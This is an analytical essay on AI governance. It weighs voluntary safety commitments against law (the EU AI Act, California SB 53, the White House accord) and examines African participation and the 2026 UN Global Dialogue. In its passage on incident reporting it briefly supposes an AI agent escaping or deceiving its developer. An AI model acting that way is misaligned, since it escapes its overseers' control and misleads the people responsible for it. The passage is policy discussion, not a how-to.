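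OpenAI has signed the EU Code of Practice too, but it told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident. It later reported the July break-in to the AI Office anyway. A duty evidently does not ensure that every company prepares for it in the same way.

Meta refused to sign the EU Code of Practice but must still obey the AI Act. In its newer framework, Meta explains in more detail how it identifies risks and promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the safety index. The timing is consistent with the law having influenced Meta, although the company may also have decided that more capable models needed more careful rules.

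Mistral AI is harder for supporters of law to explain. It is based in France and signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code of Practice, yet it had published no safety framework by June 2026 and came last in the index. Mistral may have written a framework that outsiders cannot see, because signatories of the Code must give theirs to the AI Office rather than to the public. The AI Office also had no power to fine Mistral at that point.

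China also has binding rules on AI. The experts thought the grades of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation. They also criticised both companies for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government, which suggests that companies may do little more than the law requires.

The European Union's data protection law has applied since May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about a month later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. In 2024, Meta postponed plans to train its models on European users' posts after the Irish regulator asked it to wait.

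Judging by these cases, a European regulator can change a foreign AI company's conduct within weeks. But in both, the regulator had singled out one company and one practice, so they are weaker evidence about companies that nobody is investigating. Compliance with the AI Act's duties on frontier models is also harder to check from outside than a new privacy form on a website, because those duties mostly concern testing and security inside the company.

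### How the safety framework became a legal duty

A voluntary promise may also matter because legislators later copy it. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. The first company published one that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote their own. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Seoul commitments drew on all three companies' frameworks. Two years after the first policy, the idea was in both the EU Code of Practice and a California law, Senate Bill 53.

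| Text | Who needs a framework | What it requires on thresholds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that sign | The company chooses them and explains how | None |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Measurable levels of risk, including one that the model has not reached | Fines under the AI Act if the company breaks the law itself |
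| California's Senate Bill 53, 2025 | Large frontier developers | The company describes how it defines and assesses them | Up to $1 million per violation |

The Californian law made the Seoul promise a legal duty for large developers, including those that had not signed it. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine in California, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

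A fine of $1 million is also tiny for a large developer, and far below the maximum under the AI Act.

Legislators have required companies to have a framework but have set far fewer requirements for its contents. In California, for example, a developer still chooses its own thresholds. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks may encourage them to promise less. In February 2026, the month after the Californian law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally from its policy. Competition explains that decision at least as well as the law does, but companies' lawyers will probably review promises more carefully once they are legally enforceable.

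California and New York also wrote the promise to share information about dangers into law. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Both shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both states define these incidents fairly narrowly. An AI agent that escapes without hurting anyone might not count, unless it deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

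This history supports the claim that soft law can become hard law, but the Seoul summit deserves only part of the credit. California legislators could have copied the idea directly from companies that had frameworks before the summit. The summit probably helped mainly by making such frameworks normal across the industry, which made it harder for companies to tell legislators that the duty was impractical.

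### The White House accord and its auditors

The newest test of voluntary commitments is an AI safety accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

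The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. The companies face no penalty if they miss the deadline. According to Stan, the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

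By early January, the public should be able to see which companies say they have hired an auditor. It will take longer to learn what the auditors are allowed to examine, whether they can talk to staff freely, and whether they will publish anything. An auditor who checks only that a company has a safety policy would add little to what outsiders already know.

Some of the six companies are better tests of the accord's influence than others. Anthropic had already promised to commission outside reviews of whether it follows its own framework, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes, so its choice of an auditor will be weak evidence. The safety index's experts found no audit arrangements in the frameworks of Google DeepMind or xAI and urged Meta to create some. If these three companies give auditors real access within a few months, the accord will probably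 deserve some of the credit.

Even that would not fully prove that voluntary commitments work. The companies know that the administration may turn the accord into law, so they might comply to prevent a stricter version. The threat of regulation would then be part of the reason they complied, along with publicity and peer pressure.

### What would settle the matter

A convincing study would measure the same practices before and after a promise, and compare companies that signed with similar ones that did not. Wang and colleagues could not do this because they scored the White House pledges only once and only among signatories. Researchers could still do it for the accord by comparing its six signatories with Amazon and Microsoft, which build advanced models but did not sign. They could record now which developers have independent auditors and what those auditors may see, then check again in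 a year.

Supporters of voluntary commitments would have a much stronger case if a company withheld a profitable model because its own published threshold required it, even as a competitor released a similar one. The company would have kept its promise despite a strong commercial incentive to break it. If companies instead keep revising thresholds that their models are about to reach, governments will have good reason to stop relying on such promises.

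To judge whether law changes what companies do, researchers could study whether their conduct changes now that the AI Office can impose fines. They could compare the summaries of training content that the AI Act requires with what the same developers disclosed before, and look for models that a company delayed, tested again or changed after a request from the AI Office. Longer documents alone would be weak evidence, because a company can hire more lawyers without doing more testing.

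Both sides need evidence from inside the companies. An auditor or regulator with access to test results and internal messages could see whether a safety team raised an objection, who overruled it, and whether the release date moved. Published frameworks rarely contain that information, and neither the accord nor the EU Code of Practice guarantees that the public will see it.

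## Who takes part in making the rules

The AI Act and the White House accord will affect people in Lagos and Nairobi, although no African government had a vote on either. Supporters of small groups defend this on practical grounds, arguing that a few governments with similar economies can agree quickly and get the right companies to take part. The G7 produced the Hiroshima Code of Conduct in little more than five months. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, leaders discussed regulation over lunch with AI executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

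The African Union and many developing countries say that rules written without them will not fit their circumstances and will give them little reason to comply. Malawi's technology minister told a UN meeting in July 2026 that his country lacked reliable energy, affordable data and digital skills, "yet we are expected to meet the same high standards". He said Malawi therefore had to choose between unacceptable risks and being left behind, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the session, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) describe a cycle of dependency and exclusion in which countries with weaker education and infrastructure have less access to decisions on AI, and Western governments and companies then write frameworks that often overlook those countries' priorities.

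### Counting who belongs

In 2024 a UN advisory body counted how many countries had joined seven prominent AI governance initiatives that it had selected from outside the UN. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that seven countries belonged to all seven and 118, most of them in the global South, belonged to none. The other 68 of the UN's 193 members belonged to some. The report covered these initiatives: the OECD AI Principles, the G20's AI principles, a G7 ministers' statement, a declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement.

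The figure of seven countries is weak evidence because only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so at most seven countries could have joined every initiative. The figure of 118 is better evidence, but it also depends on which initiatives the advisory body sampled. The body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, all of which developing countries could help negotiate. It also gave countries no credit for initiatives they had joined only through the European Union or the African Union.

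The count is now out of date. If the advisory body added the New Delhi declaration, which 87 countries endorsed, the number with no part in anything would probably fall. But a government can endorse a text without having influenced a word of it. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) still found that over 100 countries had "no meaningful voice in AI governance". (The ITU is the International Telecommunication Union.)

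### African seats

African governments have signed more of the summit declarations over time, but so has everyone else.

| Group | Countries | African countries | African share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 | 12 | 14% |
| UN membership, for comparison | 193 | 54 | 28% |

The number of African signatories quadrupled between the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits, but their share of all signatories rose by only three percentage points. That share is still half of what it would be if African countries took part at the same rate as the rest of the world. Counting signatures can understate influence, however. At the Paris summit, the African Union signed as an organisation, and the ITU credits the African Union and India with an active role in shaping the outcome.

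Kenya is the only African member of the International Network, and its membership may have made a practical difference. The network's second joint test found weak safeguards in Kiswahili, a language that a group of only rich countries might not have tested. But one member cannot represent a continent with well over a thousand languages, most of which no institute has tested.

The African Union became a permanent member of the G20 in September 2023. Until then, South Africa had been the only African member. The G20 works by consensus, so the Union can object to a text before leaders adopt it, provided its own 55 members agree on the objection. But it joined four years after G20 leaders had welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

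### How European rules reach African law

The European Union affects African companies mainly through its market. If a firm in Lagos sells credit-scoring software to a bank in Lisbon, it will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027. Maintaining a second version for Nigerian banks would cost money, so the firm may sell them the European one. Nigerian borrowers would then get some protection that their own parliament never voted for. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels Effect, but it does not extend to firms that sell only in Nigeria.

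Legislators have a related incentive because the European Union restricts exports of personal data. Data can move freely to a foreign country only if the European Commission has found that the country's law offers adequate protection. A government that wants its call centres and software firms to handle European data therefore has a reason to write a law that the Commission will recognise. Kenya and the Commission opened talks on such a finding in May 2024.

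Kenya borrowed much of the wording of its rules on automated decisions from European Union and British law. Section 35 of its Data Protection Act, which protects people such as a trader refused a loan by software alone, covers "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation uses the same words. The procedure in the rest of section 35 closely resembles the one in section 14 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018.

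This kind of copying has helped Kenyans by giving them a usable right years before any AI law. But the Kenyan parliament did not copy the penalties, so a company can have almost the same duty in both places but much less reason to fear breaking it in Kenya.

The evidence on AI policy is less direct. Pollicy (2025), a Ugandan civic technology organisation, argues that the Brussels Effect helps explain why African AI strategies resemble one another. Another possible explanation is that their drafters read the same OECD and UNESCO principles. Legislators do not always follow the European model. According to Vellum's *The AI Scramble*, one of the most contested questions about Kenya's AI bill is whether to adopt a centralised system of risk categories like the EU's or something more flexible. The bill's duty to reduce job losses has no equivalent in the AI Act.

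Claims about European funding are the hardest to check. A French public development bank co-produced a report on African and European AI governance with Lawyers Hub, the Nairobi organisation that indexes African AI policy. According to iAfrica, the report recommended a regulatory dialogue between the African Union and the European Union, and a $200 million fund to strengthen AI governance in Africa. This shows that European money supports African work on AI governance, but not that funders get particular clauses in return.

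In its Continental AI Strategy, the African Union thanks UNESCO for technical support and lists contributors mostly from African institutions and none from EU bodies. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) found that the African Union consistently rejects imported ethics and regulatory "mimicry" in its documents. European influence seems strongest in national data protection laws and much weaker in the African Union's own texts.

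### Three digital empires and a reply

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford offers a broader theory of why some governments' choices matter everywhere. She identifies three centres of power over technology. The American model relies on private enterprise, the Chinese one on state direction and industrial capacity, and the European one on regulation. Each model spreads through infrastructure and trade. African governments run services on American cloud platforms and use Chinese equipment in their telecoms networks, and African exporters want European customers. Once a ministry has built its systems around one supplier, switching is expensive, so the supplier's standards tend to stay in place.

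Spiniello accepts most of this, but she objects that the theory explains how rules spread and explains poorly where ideas about the rules come from. It identifies three centres, and everyone else appears mainly as a recipient of European law, American platforms or Chinese infrastructure. Scholars who use only this theory may miss priorities that African governments set for themselves, and so repeat the inequality they are trying to explain.

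She argues that the African Union can agree on priorities early and bring them to negotiations before others have settled the agenda. She does not claim that it is a fourth empire. It has no large single market to close to foreign companies and no frontier developers. She also recognises the obstacle that even when a meeting is open to everyone, a few participants may still control the infrastructure, the agenda and the concepts.

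Bradford and Spiniello are partly answering different questions. Bradford gives the better answer on whose rules a company in Lagos must follow now, since the African Union's strategy binds no company. Spiniello's argument should be tested by whether something African governments asked for appears in a text that others wrote. The United Nations recently provided an opportunity to check this.

### The UN's scientific panel

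The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. The process began in 2023, when the Secretary-General convened an advisory body, according to Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026). Nearly three years passed before the first dialogue met, which supports the argument that small groups are faster.

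The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. Tanner and colleagues report the panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The panel also concluded that the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, not just unequal access to it.

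Like the *International AI Safety Report*, the panel makes no policy recommendations, because its chairs think this would politicise the evidence. According to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the first day in Geneva, its working group on governance told delegates that it could hardly measure what governance achieves and lacked evidence from the global South. Much of the research meant to inform the rules therefore leaves out countries that have had little say in making them.

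### The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Some accounts give the figure as 193, which is the number of UN members entitled to take part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. The EU's diplomatic service gives higher figures, more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

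At the first UN Global AI Dialogue, most countries had three minutes to speak, while heads of state or government and speakers for groups had five. The microphone switched off automatically at the limit. On the second afternoon, the chairs ran out of time and apologised to governments that were still waiting. African representatives complained that high visa refusal rates keep their experts out of global dialogues, and someone proposed an "AI passport" as a remedy (Richardson, 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*).

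The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, rather than a minister. She told delegates that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to meet new challenges, and offered to share American AI with partner countries. She was more diplomatic than her colleague Michael Kratsios, who had said in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

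China took nearly the opposite position on the forum. Its ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and said countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Zambia's ambassador, speaking for a group of countries that China and Zambia lead together, urged states not to apply unilateral economic measures that break international law. This fits China's complaints about American limits on chips, although developing countries have their own reasons to dislike sanctions.

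China and the United States are also forming their own international groups. Less than two weeks after the Geneva meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the organization had few African members and no Western ones, and thought it offered no clear commitments. The American equivalent is Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, which had 24 signatories by the end of June.

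The European Union praised the scientific panel and asked that it work free of outside pressure. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU warned of a race to the bottom and offered to share its experience of regulation, but did not ask other countries to adopt the AI Act.

African governments largely agreed on what they lacked. Uganda pointed out that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing power, and Zimbabwe supported the Secretary-General's proposal for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing. They agreed less on rules. Eswatini's prime minister said voluntary principles were not enough and called for rules that people can audit and remedies they can use. Lesotho preferred to work through existing regulators in each sector. The *Submission to the UN call for written input* from the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African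 research organisation, combined the two approaches, proposing flexible principles for most uses and a global convention to set firm limits.

### What came out of the meeting

The dialogue produced no treaty or declaration, and it doesn't require any government to act. Its main result is a summary by the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who saw four areas of emerging agreement. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office (ODET), lists these as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

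The summary does contain some evidence for Spiniello. The chairs wrote that countries need "capacity, not access alone", which is close to what the African Union had argued since 2024 and what African ministers repeated in Geneva. Speaking for the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, Uruguay made the same case, and Indonesia's minister summed up her position as "capacity before compliance". The African Union probably helped to make capacity a central subject, but it was part of a very large majority asking for it.

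That majority consisted of governments. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. A wider forum may therefore choose different priorities as well as weaker wording. People will disagree about whether that is a loss. A minister whose hospitals lack electricity, for example, has good reasons to worry about computing power before loss of control over AI.

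The UN also launched an improved online directory of more than 1,000 AI projects across its agencies, where officials can look for training or fellowships. It is useful but modest. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any session after that.

### Whether more members mean weaker texts

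Critics of large forums expect them to produce vague texts, because everyone has to accept every word. Two subjects allow a rough test of this claim, because both small and large groups have addressed them.

| Subject | Text | Governments | What it says | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | G7 declaration, Evian, 2026 | 7, with the EU | Build in safety, suit AI systems to the user's age, and act together against AI-generated abuse images | None |
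| Children | UN chairs' summary, 2026 | 163 delegations present | Consider children's protection at every stage of an AI system's life | None |
| Social scoring | AI Act, 2024 | 27 | Prohibits it where it leads to unjustified or unrelated harm | Up to 7% of turnover |
| Social scoring | UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | 193 | AI systems "should not be used" for it | None |

The texts on children support the critics. The G7 leaders gave examples that a company could act on, such as chatbots that adapt their language for young users, but the UN chairs named only a general aim. The comparison is a little unfair to the UN, because the G7 leaders negotiated and adopted a declaration, while the chairs in Geneva were describing a discussion. Nobody there tried to agree on a detailed commitment, so it is unclear whether they could have done so.

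Nearly every country in the world, however, accepted a plain sentence in UNESCO's recommendation against social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. The sentence is broader than the AI Act's prohibition, which has conditions attached, and it also rules out mass surveillance. China accepted it despite widespread criticism of its own surveillance. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time, so it had no need to object.

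Governments may have agreed to such clear wording because no court could hold them to it. A large forum can therefore end up with rules that are either vague or not binding, and we can't tell which from the number of members. The European Union made rules that are both precise and binding with 27 members, nearly four times as many as the G7, because those members had already agreed to majority votes and a common court. The African Union has twice as many members as the EU but has neither majority votes nor a common court for AI.

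A group can also start small and grow. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, but every UN member has since ratified it. Money was a large part of the reason. China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund that would help poorer ones pay to comply. African governments support a similar global fund for AI. The ozone negotiators had an easier subject, though, because they could list the chemicals they wanted to phase out, while governments still disagree about which AI systems are dangerous.
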